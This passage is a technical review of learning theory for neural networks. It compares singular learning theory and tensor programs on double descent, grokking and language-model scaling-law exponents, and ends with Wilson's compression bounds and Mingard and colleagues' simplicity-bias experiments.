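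Nakkiran and colleagues prove that with the best κ, more data never raises the expected error in this setting, whatever β is. In a related model that uses random combinations of the inputs, larger models are never worse either. These results depend on how the data is distributed. In their counterexample, 98% of examples measure one weight without noise, and the rest measure another with noise of ±20. No single penalty suits both weights, so going from one example to two raises the expected error slightly, from below 8.157 to above 8.179.

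They also trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of weight decay. Most of the peak disappeared when they used the best amount for each width. But no single amount was best for every width, so using the same amount for all widths may still produce a peak. Early stopping usually removed the peak in the 2019 experiments, but not for ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-100 with correct labels.

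### Why an infinitely wide network has no peak

Tensor programs fix the dataset and the number of training steps, then let the width go to infinity. In the linear example, this corresponds to fixing $n$ and letting $p$ grow. The variance then goes to zero far to the right of the peak, so the limit doesn't reveal that there was a peak. If you fix $p$ and let $n$ grow instead, the variance also goes to zero, but to the left of the peak.

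To keep the peak, $n$ and $p$ have to grow together. If their ratio $r = p/n$ stays fixed, the variance approaches

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{r}{1-r}\ \text{ for } r<1, \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{1}{r-1}\ \text{ for } r>1$$

which peaks at $r=1$. The result therefore depends on the order in which width and data go to infinity.

In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019), Hastie, Montanari and colleagues studied the perfect fit with the smallest weight norm, for linear inputs and for the outputs of a random hidden layer. They found double descent in both cases. In 2020, Ben Adlam and Jeffrey Pennington did a similar calculation for the NTK and found that test error can peak again well beyond the interpolation threshold.

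These results are about wide networks, but they mostly use random matrix theory to find the distribution of the singular values. The Master Theorem does not apply directly, because it assumes that the list of instructions and vectors stays fixed as the width grows. Here the number of training examples grows with the width, and each example adds vectors to the list.

Tensor programs can still describe where the second descent ends, and under µP they can do so for networks that learn features, whereas the calculations above keep the hidden layer or the kernel fixed. But neither kind of calculation gives the height of the peak in networks that train every layer, which is where Nakkiran and colleagues found it. Vyas and colleagues also found some of their largest disagreements between widths with wrong labels, which make double descent strongest.

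### What SLT can say near the threshold

In SLT, λ can be far below its upper limit of half the number of parameters, so a very large model can generalise well. But λ does not necessarily fall as a model grows. The point where the number of parameters equals the number of examples, $n$, also has no special role in this account, because λ does not depend on $n$.

The linear example shows how much the formula leaves out. This model is regular, so λ is $p/2$. With Gaussian noise, the λ/n law then corresponds to an excess squared error of $\sigma^2p/n$. Least squares has the same leading term, but below the threshold its exact variance is

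$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1} = \sigma^2\left(\frac pn + \frac{p(p+1)}{n^2} + \dots\right)$$

With 90 parameters and 100 examples, the first term is 0.9 and the full sum is 10. The peak comes entirely from the later terms, which become negligible only when there are many more examples than parameters. Above the threshold, the law keeps rising with $p$, reaching 10 at 1,000 parameters, although the smallest perfect fit has an excess error of only 1. The law therefore predicts neither the peak nor the second descent.

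If λ grows slowly with width, as in Watanabe's tanh network, the test loss curve would flatten but not peak. If λ falls with depth, as in Aoyagi's linear networks, test loss could fall as the model grows, but this fall would have no connection to the size of the training set.

Under SLT's formulas, extra data also can't raise the test loss, at least to leading order. If the posterior stays on one solution, its test loss is $L+\lambda/n$, which falls as $n$ grows. When the posterior switches to a solution whose $\lambda$ is higher by $\Delta$, the two free energies are equal, so the new solution's loss $L$ must be lower by $\Delta\log n/n$. The higher $\lambda$ adds only $\Delta/n$ to the test loss, so the switch lowers it for any realistic $n$.

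This may be correct for Bayesian learners. An ideal Bayesian learner can't do worse with more data, on average over problems drawn from its prior, because it could ignore the extra example. The same linear model also shows why Bayesian averaging might remove the peak. Ridge regression gives exactly the average prediction of a Bayesian learner with a Gaussian prior on the weights. The best κ corresponds to the right prior variance, so the last column of the table shows the error of a Bayesian learner with that variance. But if the prior variance is 100 times too large, the excess error is about 4.6 at 100 parameters, compared with about 1 at 50. The peak comes back because of the prior, which in SLT affects only the terms that stay bounded as $n$ grows.

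In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) tested Bayesian averaging on convolutional networks of different widths. They ran eight SGLD chains per width, using a Gaussian prior and the true posterior temperature, and averaged the predicted probabilities. On CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels, ordinary SGD showed the usual peak in test loss, but the averaged predictions showed no pronounced peak. With entirely random labels, the test loss near the peak was 8.66 for SGD and 2.30 for the average, which matches pure guessing, the best possible result in this case.

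So a Bayesian learner may well avoid the peak, though this experiment doesn't settle it. Running the chains longer changed the test loss by at most 0.019, but the individual predictions were still shifting, so the chains may not have reached the posterior. Part of the improvement comes from averaging itself. Cheng and Spiegel found that, with 20% random labels, averaging 32 ordinary SGD networks was enough to remove the rise in test error between two widths near the peak. With entirely random labels, averaging 16 networks made the peak smaller but did not remove it.

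They argue that a single fitted network predicts worse because it ignores all the other parameter settings that fit, and that this effect is largest near the threshold. They support this with an upper bound on test loss that doesn't use λ, and they haven't shown that the bound is tight. They also write that nobody has shown SLT to explain double descent directly "in full generality". Nobody seems to have derived the double descent curve from SLT, even for a simple model. If the Bayesian results hold up, SLT describes a learner that mostly avoids the peak, and the peak is explained by how SGD differs from that learner.

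### Is the second descent a matter of counting?

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues that, outside deep learning, the second descent comes from plotting two different ways of adding parameters on one axis. Its clearest example is an experiment with decision trees by Belkin and colleagues. A decision tree splits the data into groups called leaves, and it can have at most one leaf per training example. To add parameters beyond that limit, Belkin and colleagues averaged several full-sized trees. The horizontal axis therefore measured the size of one tree up to the limit and the number of trees beyond it.

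Curth and colleagues varied tree size and the number of trees separately. When they grew larger trees but kept the number fixed, test error followed a U-shaped curve or levelled off. When they added more trees of a fixed size, test error fell. They could move or remove the peak by changing the point at which they switched from growing larger trees to adding more.

Linear regression has two such quantities too, though they are harder to see. Curth and colleagues prove that the smallest perfect fit with more than $n$ features is the same as ordinary least squares on $n$ combinations of those features. Beyond $n$ features, extra features only improve these combinations and don't add more of them to fit. By changing when they switched from adding combinations to improving them, they produced curves with several peaks, including some in models that never fitted their training data exactly.

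They also propose counting effective parameters instead of actual ones. All the models they study predict with a weighted sum of the training answers, $\hat f(x)=\sum_i w_i(x)\,y_i$, and the effective number of parameters is $n$ times the average of $\sum_i w_i(x)^2$ over new inputs. When they plotted test error against this number, the double descent curve became U-shaped.

In the earlier linear example, the 1,000-parameter model has only 11 effective parameters, while the 90-parameter model has 1,000. With fixed weights, the variance of a prediction is $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i(x)^2$, so the effective count is the variance multiplied by $n/\sigma^2$. Plotting error against the effective count therefore removes a peak that comes from variance. This is a sensible way to compare models, but you still need the singular values to explain why the variance falls again.

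Curth and colleagues leave open whether their explanation of double descent applies to deep networks. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) applies the effective parameter count to networks with one hidden layer that learn to tell cats from dogs. Past the threshold, the effective counts on new images and training images begin to differ as test error falls. A similar gap appears during grokking.

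### Does grokking have the same cause?

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) go further and argue in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* that the two are one phenomenon. They describe three kinds of pattern that compete during training. A heuristic is learned quickly and generalises well, memorisation comes a little later and generalises badly, and a slowly learned pattern generalises well and eventually dominates.

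Suppose the heuristic handles 60% of examples, both training and new, so test accuracy is 60%. The network then memorises every training example in a way that never works on new ones. In the model, new examples that both patterns handle count as half correct, so test accuracy drops to 30%. Finally, the network learns the slow pattern, which handles 90% of examples and takes over wherever it applies, and test accuracy rises to 93%. This is double descent over training time. If the heuristic handles only 2% of examples and the slow pattern handles all of them, test accuracy goes from 2% to 1% to 100%, which looks like grokking.

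The model shows that the two curves could have the same cause. It is only weak evidence that they do, because each pattern has four adjustable numbers (its speed, its timing, how many training examples it handles and how well it generalises), so the model could produce many other curves too.

Davies and colleagues also made the new prediction that grokking would appear as a function of model size. They trained transformers of different widths on division modulo 97, each for 400,000 steps. As predicted, test loss first fell with width, then rose sharply around the size at which networks could fit the training set, and fell again for larger networks. But wider networks may learn faster, in which case comparing widths after a fixed number of steps partly repeats the comparison over training time.

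They also noticed a small double descent in the original grokking run. Early in training, the network learns that 0 divided by anything is 0, so test accuracy rises slightly above chance. Then, as it memorises, it does worse than chance on the remaining problems.

Weight decay is a problem for the unified account. It usually speeds up grokking, but Davies and colleagues cite studies of double descent in which weight decay stopped networks from learning slow features. They suggest that in grokking it mainly hinders memorisation. This is plausible, but they don't test it in the paper.

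Double descent over model size is the hardest kind to explain in the same way as grokking. In linear regression, each fit is an exact solution, so there is no training time in which a pattern could be learned slowly. The peak in test error comes from noise in directions where the inputs barely vary. Grokking on arithmetic tasks involves no label noise and happens long after the interpolation threshold. Even if both occur in the same network, a fix for one may not work for the other.

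Double descent over training time is a better candidate for explanation. Davies and colleagues cite Heckel and Yilmaz, who removed it by adjusting the learning rates of different layers so that the layers learned at the same pace. This is similar to Kumar and colleagues' account of grokking as late feature learning.

*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) proposes another unified explanation, based on competition between circuits that memorise and circuits that generalise. It predicts that test error will peak as model size increases only when training data are scarce. With more data, performance should improve steadily with model size. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) reviews several such proposals and concludes that the mechanism in deep networks is not fully understood.

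## Can either theory explain scaling laws?

As language models grow, their test loss usually falls as a power law, which is a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes. A theory that explains this should give the exponent, which sets the line's slope, without fitting it to the curve.

### The measured exponents

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Test loss was proportional to $n^{-0.095}$ when performance was limited by the number of training tokens, $n$, and to $N^{-0.076}$ when it was limited by the number of parameters, $N$. Doubling the data therefore cut the loss by about 6%, and doubling the model size by about 5%. The network's shape mattered much less. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss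 of one with 48 narrower layers.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 larger models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and added a floor to the formula:

$$L(N,n) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{n^{\beta}}$$

The floor $E$ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed most of the data from a published plot and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early.

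| | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.095 | none |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 1.69 |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 1.82 |

Much of the difference between the first row and the others probably comes from the floor. For a very large model, the refitted formula gives a loss of 2.88 after a billion tokens and 2.28 after ten billion. If a power law with no floor is drawn through these two points, its exponent is 0.10, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.095. So a theory has to predict the floor as well, or at least it must be clear which exponent the theory is about.

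Recent work has corrected the formulas further. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports that a power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low for a 12-billion-parameter model. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), Hoffmann and colleagues' formula describes existing models well, but its predictions for larger models become less accurate as the gap in computation grows. The formula in *Skaling* (2026) combines features of both older formulas. In one test, its most distant predictions had about a sixth of the error of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, but in another the error was only slightly smaller.

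Researchers also disagree about whether the exponents vary. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that they are fixed at about 1/3 for model size and training time, and that the architecture and data change only the coefficients. The paper calls this a hypothesis that still needs full verification. The refitted exponents are compatible with it, since each has a standard error of 0.02, but *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) found that changing the input data strongly affected the exponents.

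### SLT and an exponent of one

In SLT, the excess test loss is λ/n, so at fixed λ the exponent for data is 1, and doubling the data would halve the excess loss. With an exponent of 0.366, doubling the data cuts the excess loss by only 22%, and halving it takes nearly seven times as much data.

λ need not stay fixed, however, because larger datasets can favour more complicated solutions. Suppose the best solution with learning coefficient λ has a loss of $c\lambda^{-q}$ above the floor, where $c$ and $q$ are constants. Apart from a term that is the same for all solutions, its free energy is

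$$n\,c\lambda^{-q} + \lambda\log n$$

This is smallest when λ is proportional to $(n/\log n)^{1/(1+q)}$. If you ignore the logarithms, the excess test loss then falls like

$$n^{-q/(1+q)}$$

For $q = 3/7$, λ grows like $n^{0.7}$ and the excess loss falls like $n^{-0.3}$. Going from a million to a billion examples multiplies λ by about 126 and divides the excess loss by about 8. If λ were fixed, the excess loss would fall by a factor of 1,000.

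SLT is therefore compatible with the slow improvement of language models, but this calculation doesn't explain it. It gives 0.3 only because $q$ has the value that produces 0.3, so it replaces one unexplained power law with another. To explain the improvement, someone would have to derive $q$ from the architecture and the text, or measure the LLC of models trained on different amounts of data and find that it grows like $n^{0.7}$. Nobody seems to have done either. Hoogland and colleagues' LLC curves for a small language model can't show how the LLC grows with the amount of data, because they follow a single training run.

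Another difficulty is that λ can't exceed half the number of parameters, so in a model of fixed size it must eventually stop growing, and the exponent then returns to 1. SLT also doesn't explain the exponent for model size, because that exponent describes how the best achievable loss falls as networks grow, and SLT takes the best achievable loss as given.

An exponent of 1 can also arise without SLT. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* shows that it follows whenever there is a well-behaved limit of infinite data or infinite width, and calls this kind of scaling variance-limited. If the loss approaches its infinite-width value smoothly, the gap shrinks like 1/width. The number of parameters, $N$, grows with the square of the width, so the gap would shrink like $N^{-0.5}$, compared with about $N^{-0.35}$ in language models. The slower power laws belong to a different regime, which the paper calls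 resolution-limited, where more data or parameters let the network pick up finer detail.

### Exponents from the spectrum of the data

Kernel methods can supply the missing $q$. A kernel's spectrum is the list of speeds at which it learns the different directions of a task. Suppose that learning the first $k$ directions leaves a loss of $k^{-q}$. If the answers are noisy, each direction the model fits adds an error of about $1/n$, so the excess loss is roughly

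$$k^{-q} + \frac kn$$

The best $k$ is proportional to $n^{1/(1+q)}$, and the excess loss falls like $n^{-q/(1+q)}$. This is the same formula as before, with the number of learned directions in place of λ, but you can now measure $q$ without training a series of networks. If the speeds fall like $k^{-a}$ and the part of the task left after $k$ directions falls like $k^{-ab}$, then $q = ab$. A small $b$ means that much of the task lies in directions the kernel learns slowly. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) proves an equivalent formula for kernel regression when $a$ is greater than 1.

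Tensor programs contribute the kernel, the fixed NTK of the lazy regime. But how fast the kernel's spectrum decays on photographs or text depends on the data, so a theorem about width can't determine the decay rate.

An earlier proposal replaces the whole spectrum with a single quantity, the number of coordinates $d$ needed to describe typical inputs. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, predict an exponent for model size of about $4/d$. They confirmed this in artificial tasks where they could vary $d$. For language, the implied value of $d$ depends heavily on the floor. An exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, while 0.348 implies about 11.

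Power-law scaling may not require a power law in the data. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) point out that *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found such scaling in artificial tasks whose data has no power law, such as predicting random walks on graphs.

### How feature learning changes the exponent

Fixed kernels also give the wrong scaling exponents for many networks. In *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), a model with random, fixed features reproduced the scaling of linearised networks, but networks that learned features had substantially different exponents for compute.

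Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, calculated the change in a two-layer linear model that can strengthen or weaken its initial features during training but can't create entirely new ones. Each training step uses fresh examples, so training time also measures the amount of data.

In the lazy regime, the model learns direction $k$ at speed $k^{-a}$. After time $t$ it has learned about the first $t^{1/a}$ directions, which leaves a loss of $t^{-b}$. With feature learning, the kernel grows and speeds up the rest of training. If the loss falls like $t^{-z}$ on a hard task, the kernel grows like $t^{1-z}$. Training for time $t$ then achieves as much as lazy training for time $t^{2-z}$, so the loss is also $t^{-b(2-z)}$. The two expressions agree if

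$$z = b(2-z), \qquad\text{so}\qquad z = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This applies if $b$ is below 1, which Bordelon and colleagues say is typical of real datasets. For easier tasks, feature learning can lower the loss but leaves the exponent unchanged. The last two columns show an example with $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0.3$:

| What grows | Lazy exponent | Feature-learning exponent | Lazy, example | Feature learning, example |
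|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | $b$ | $2b/(1+b)$ | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Model size | $ab$ | $ab$ | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Computation, divided optimally | $ab/(1+a)$ | $2ab/(a(1+b)+2)$ | 0.18 | 0.23 |

The researchers tested these exponents on nonlinear networks, where their derivation doesn't guarantee that the exponents hold. Networks that learned functions on a circle followed the predictions closely across different targets and activation functions. The predictions also held on a dataset of a million computer-generated handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5m, convolutional networks followed them at first and then improved faster than predicted, perhaps because they learned features that the theoretical model can't represent. The theoretical model also assumes squared error and SGD, whereas language models use a logarithmic loss and adaptive optimisers.

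Bordelon and colleagues derived these exponents using dynamical mean-field theory rather than tensor programs. This method from physics replaces the interactions of many random variables with equations for their average behaviour. It let them include the effects of finite model size and finite batches, and they obtained the power laws by approximating the equations' solutions at long times. The Master Theorem covers only a fixed number of training steps, so it doesn't show how fast the loss falls as training continues.

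Simon and colleagues expect that a theory of scaling laws will have to take model size and dataset size to infinity together, because an infinitely large model can fit any fixed dataset perfectly.

### Training curves that coincide

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found evidence for such a joint limit. They used µP to train transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters on images and on records of chess games. They trained larger models for longer, so that each made the best use of its computation. For each model, they subtracted an estimated floor from the loss, divided the result by its final value and plotted it against the fraction of training completed.

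The curves for all model sizes fell on top of one another. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the differences between sizes late in training became smaller than those typically seen between runs of the same model with different random seeds.

You can derive this for a constant learning rate if you assume that the loss has the form

$$L(t,N) = L_0 + t^{-\mu} + N^{-\nu}$$

in suitable units. Computation is proportional to $tN$, and for a fixed amount of it the loss is lowest when $\mu t^{-\mu} = \nu N^{-\nu}$. After a fraction $x$ of training, the excess loss divided by its final value is then

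$$\frac{\nu x^{-\mu}+\mu}{\nu+\mu}$$

The result no longer depends on the model size $N$. For example, if both exponents are 0.35, every model's excess loss halfway through training is 14% above its final value.

µP helps to produce this agreement. When Qiu and colleagues trained plain networks of different widths with the same learning rate instead, the curves separated, even for small networks whose final losses were almost identical. But the curves for chess also separated when training time grew too quickly with model size. The collapse is therefore a sensitive test of the whole training recipe, not of µP alone. It also can't explain the exponents, because the derivation assumes the power laws and works for any values of μ and ν.

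### Predicting the exponent from text

Cagnetta and colleagues have come closest to predicting the data exponent of a language model. Their theory starts from how far back in a text a model can find useful information. Words that are far apart are only weakly related, so a model needs a lot of training text to distinguish the relationship from chance.

Suppose the correlation between tokens $g$ places apart falls like $g^{-c}$. Sampling noise in $n$ tokens of text is about $n^{-1/2}$, so the model can detect correlations up to a distance of about $n^{1/(2c)}$. Suppose also that the unavoidable loss, for a model that sees only the previous $g$ tokens, approaches its floor like $g^{-h}$. If the model quickly learns to use all the context within its reach, the excess loss falls like

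$$n^{-h/(2c)}$$

The researchers measured $c$ and $h$ on two collections of text, TinyStories (short stories written by language models) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles):

| Text | $h$ | $c$ | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, ten times as much text should extend the useful context by a factor of 3.7 and cut the excess loss by 35%. Cagnetta and colleagues compared the predictions with the slopes of learning curves from transformers they trained from scratch. When they fitted up to ten of the first twelve points on TinyStories, or all eight on WikiText, the 95% intervals for the measured slopes overlapped the predicted ranges. The loss curves for different context lengths also coincided when they rescaled the curves using $c$ and $h$.

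The prediction comes only partly from the text. Counting every long sequence of tokens is impractical, so the researchers estimated $h$ from the losses of models trained on the largest training set. They didn't fit $h$ to how loss changes with the amount of data, and several kinds of model gave similar values. For WikiText, they also had to choose which part of the correlation curve to use, because the curve has two slopes. The two predicted exponents differ by only about 1.6 standard errors, so the experiment is weak evidence that the exponent changes with the text.

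The derivation uses neither SLT nor tensor programs, and it doesn't rely on infinite width. Cagnetta and colleagues expect kernel methods to violate the theory's main assumption, because these methods learn too slowly from long contexts. A network therefore probably has to learn features to reach the predicted exponent. The µP limit allows feature learning, but it doesn't guarantee that the network learns the right features quickly enough.

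In April 2026, Simon and colleagues cited this work as progress but judged that no framework can yet robustly predict exponents in advance across realistic settings. That seems right, because Cagnetta and colleagues predict only the exponent for data, and their models could use only a few tens of tokens of context. The largest current models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000 tokens.

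## Do the two theories compete with each other or with simpler accounts?

SLT and tensor programs rarely contradict each other, because they idealise different parts of learning:

| | SLT | Tensor programs |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | a Bayesian posterior | SGD or Adam |
| What stays fixed | the network and the prior | the training examples and the number of steps |
| What goes to infinity | the number of examples | the width of the hidden layers |
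| What you get | free energy and expected test loss, both through λ | the trained network's output on any input, and how learning rates should change with width |

The running example is far from both limits. It has about 24 parameters per training image and about 98 training images per hidden unit.

### Does a Bayesian learner gain from learning features?

Both theories address how much a very wide network gains from learning its hidden weights, but the answer depends on which limit you take. Watanabe compares a learner that keeps its hidden weights at random values with one that learns both layers. He proves that, for any dataset of any size, the free energy of the learner with random hidden weights, averaged over the random draws, is at least as high as that of the learner that trains both layers.

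To see why, suppose two draws of the hidden weights are equally likely. The network gives the observed labels a probability of 0.01 with one draw and 0.0001 with the other. The free energies are 4.6 and 9.2, which average 6.9. A learner that averages over both draws gives the labels a probability of 0.00505, so its free energy is only 5.3. Free energy is the total loss from predicting the examples one after another. Learning the hidden weights therefore never raises that total on average, though it could raise the loss on a particular next example.

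Watanabe concludes that the advantage grows as the network widens. But if the examples are fixed while the width grows, as in the Gaussian process limit, the advantage should vanish. Every random draw of a very wide layer gives nearly the same similarities between inputs, so considering several draws doesn't help. Both conclusions can be right, because Watanabe assumes far more examples than hidden units and doesn't shrink the output weights as the width grows.

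### λ in the lazy regime

In the lazy regime, you can replace the network with its linear approximation around the initial weights. Let $\phi(x)$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters at initialisation. For squared error, the excess loss at a distance $\delta$ from a best setting is then

$$K = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top \mathcal I\,\delta, \qquad \mathcal I = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top\big]$$

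The rank $r$ of the matrix $\mathcal I$ is the number of independent directions in which changing the parameters changes the function. The posterior's width shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ in each of these directions and doesn't shrink in the others. Cullen and colleagues use this to prove that λ = r/2 for the linearised network, assuming it can represent the true function.

The two theories are connected because the nonzero eigenvalues of $\mathcal I$ are also the eigenvalues of the NTK. Tensor programs give this kernel, and λ is half the number of its nonzero eigenvalues.

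In the running example, rescaling hidden units and shifting all the scores together give 1,025 directions that have no effect on the predictions. If the images are varied enough for all the other directions to have an effect, the linearised network has a λ of about 604,000, almost exactly half the number of parameters. The full network can have a much lower λ only at settings where some units are idle or duplicated, and a lazy network stays too close to its random initial weights to reach them. So SLT's explanation of good generalisation depends on feature learning.

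But lazy networks can generalise too. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) notes that kernels and Gaussian processes derived from infinitely wide networks reach low test error on datasets such as CIFAR-10. So a low λ can't be necessary for good generalisation.

The problem is that the rank treats strong and weak directions alike. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* uses a softer count, the effective dimensionality. If the matrix has eigenvalues $a_k$ and α is the strength of the penalty on the weights, you can write it as

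$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_k \frac{n a_k}{n a_k+\alpha}$$

Suppose there are a million directions with $a_k = 1/k^2$, and α = 1. λ is 500,000, but with 10,000 examples the effective dimensionality is only 157. The weakest direction starts to contribute significantly to it only at around $10^{12}$ examples. This is the simplest form of Vaintrob's objection to SLT. The kernel's full list of eigenvalues is more useful here than λ.

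Researchers disagree about how much a fixed kernel leaves out. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) calls the NTK elegant but conceptually limited, because a kernel that never changes can't describe feature learning. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) points out, following Jacot and colleagues, that tiny changes in many units can have a large collective effect. *Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) argues that an infinitely wide random layer already contains every feature training could produce, so the output layer only has to give the useful ones more weight. It constructs a kernel limit for Adam-like training and reports that this limit performs as well as finite networks. But an output layer that can represent a function may still need far too many examples to learn it, and a kernel limit can't explain why pretraining helps.

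### λ does not depend on how you write the weights

Cullen and colleagues also prove that λ stays the same under smooth, invertible changes of parameters. For example, if the excess loss is $a^2+b^2$ and you write $b = c/10$, the region of good settings becomes ten times as long in the new coordinate, but its area is still proportional to ε, so λ is still 1.

At any finite width, you can convert a network from the NTK parametrisation to µP by multiplying the weights in each layer by a constant, so λ at a given solution seems to be the same in both. The two parametrisations must then differ in which solution training reaches, because their learning rates and initial weights differ.

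This is an inference from the theorem, and the prior complicates it. If the prior is the distribution of initial weights, the output weights in the running example have variance 1/512 under the NTK parametrisation and 1/512² under µP. A solution whose 5,120 output weights all have size $1/\sqrt{512}$ has a free energy about 1.3 million higher under the µP prior than under the NTK prior. Fitting all 50,000 images perfectly instead of guessing lowers the free energy by only 115,000, so a Bayesian learner with the µP prior would reject this solution, although its λ is the same under both priors. SLT treats this difference as a term that stays bounded as the data grows, but 50,000 images are far too few to make it negligible.

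LLC estimates also depend on the coordinates, even though the LLC itself doesn't. The sampler adds equal noise to every weight and pulls every weight back toward its starting value with equal strength, so rescaling a weight can change how much that weight contributes to the estimate. To compare estimates for µP and NTK networks, a researcher would first have to express both networks in the same coordinates.

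Finally, the argument works only at finite width. In the infinite-width limit, the conversion factors go to zero or infinity, so the change of parameters is no longer invertible.

λ's invariance is useful for comparing solutions, since you can make an ordinary measure of flatness larger or smaller just by rescaling the weights. But SGD itself depends on the coordinates, so a quantity that ignores them can't predict where SGD will go.

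### Do we need either theory?

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, a position paper by Wilson (2025), argues that double descent, the success of overparametrised models and benign overfitting (fitting noisy labels perfectly but still predicting well) are not unique to neural networks. For example, a Gaussian process can perfectly fit CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, and its test error rises gradually as the proportion of wrong labels increases, as Zhang and colleagues found for neural networks.

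Wilson says that older theory already covers all this, including a bound for any countable list of possible models. Before seeing the data, you give each model $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model satisfies

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}$$

The proof is short. For one model chosen in advance, the chance that its test error exceeds its training error by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. You allow each model $h$ a failure probability of $\delta P(h)$ and solve for $t$. The failure probabilities add up to at most $\delta$.

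If you can describe a model in $C$ bits, you can choose the prior so that $\ln(1/P(h))$ is at most about $C\ln 2 + 2\ln C$. So you can train a network, compress it and use the size of the compressed file in the bound. With 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the bound adds the following to the training error:

| Description of the trained network | Bits | Added to training error |
|---|---|---|
| All weights of the running example as 32-bit numbers | 38.7 million | 16.4 |
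| Shortest possible for a network that fits random labels in ten classes | about 166,000 | 1.07 |
| Compressed network | 10,000 | 0.26 |
| Very compressed network | 1,000 | 0.08 |

The second row shows why the bound passes the random-labels test. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels contains all the information in those labels, so nobody can compress it enough to get a useful guarantee. A network trained on true labels may be much more compressible. Wilson cites a bound by Lotfi and colleagues that guarantees, with at least 95% probability, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a model with millions of parameters.

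PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to distributions over models. Wilson points out that the probability a Bayesian model gives to the training data corresponds to a PAC-Bayes bound. The free energy in SLT is minus the logarithm of this probability. If you ignore constants, a λ of 1,000 with 50,000 examples adds $1{,}000\ln 50{,}000$, or about 10,800, to the free energy, which is as much as a description of 15,600 bits adds. SLT can therefore be seen as a way to calculate the complexity term in these bounds when there is enough data, not as a rival to them.

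### Soft preferences

Wilson's general explanation is a soft inductive bias, a preference for some solutions that doesn't rule out any others. His main example is a polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power:

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma>1$$

Suppose γ = 10 and the only training example is $x=1$, $y=1$. Among the polynomials that fit it exactly, the one with the smallest penalty is about $0.9+0.09x+0.009x^2+\dots$, which is close to a constant. With more data, the same model can learn a complicated curve or even fit pure noise. In Wilson's experiments, a 15th-degree polynomial with this kind of penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial, for every amount of data and every target he tried.

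This account seems right about why a model can have many parameters and still generalise. It doesn't explain why neural networks are biased towards compressible solutions, and Wilson calls it an open question why this bias seems stronger in larger networks. He suggests one clue is that the volume of flat solutions grows with the number of parameters, which is close to the reasoning in SLT. He also accepts that neural networks are unusual in other ways, including how they learn representations.

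*Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) expresses less confidence that older theory is enough. It estimates that researchers understand about 95% of double descent, but says that outside least squares, it is still a big challenge to work out when overfitting is harmful or benign.

### Random weights favour simple functions

Mingard and colleagues tested where the preference for simplicity comes from. They used tanh networks with ten layers of width 40 that map seven-bit inputs to 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are about $3\times10^{38}$ functions. They drew random weights 100 million times, recorded which function the network computed each time, and measured the function's complexity $K$ by how well its string compresses.

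They found that the probability of a function falls roughly like $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its complexity. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$, so the two effects cancel, and the function a random network computes is about equally likely to have any complexity. This balance is sensitive to the exponent. If the probability fell like $2^{-0.9K}$ instead, a random network would be 256 times as likely to compute a function of complexity 100 as one of complexity 20.

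Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simple functions by increasing the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8. At 8, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the much larger number of complex ones. They trained both kinds of network on 64 inputs and tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weaker preference did much worse on simple targets, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones. A learner that chose at random among all the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

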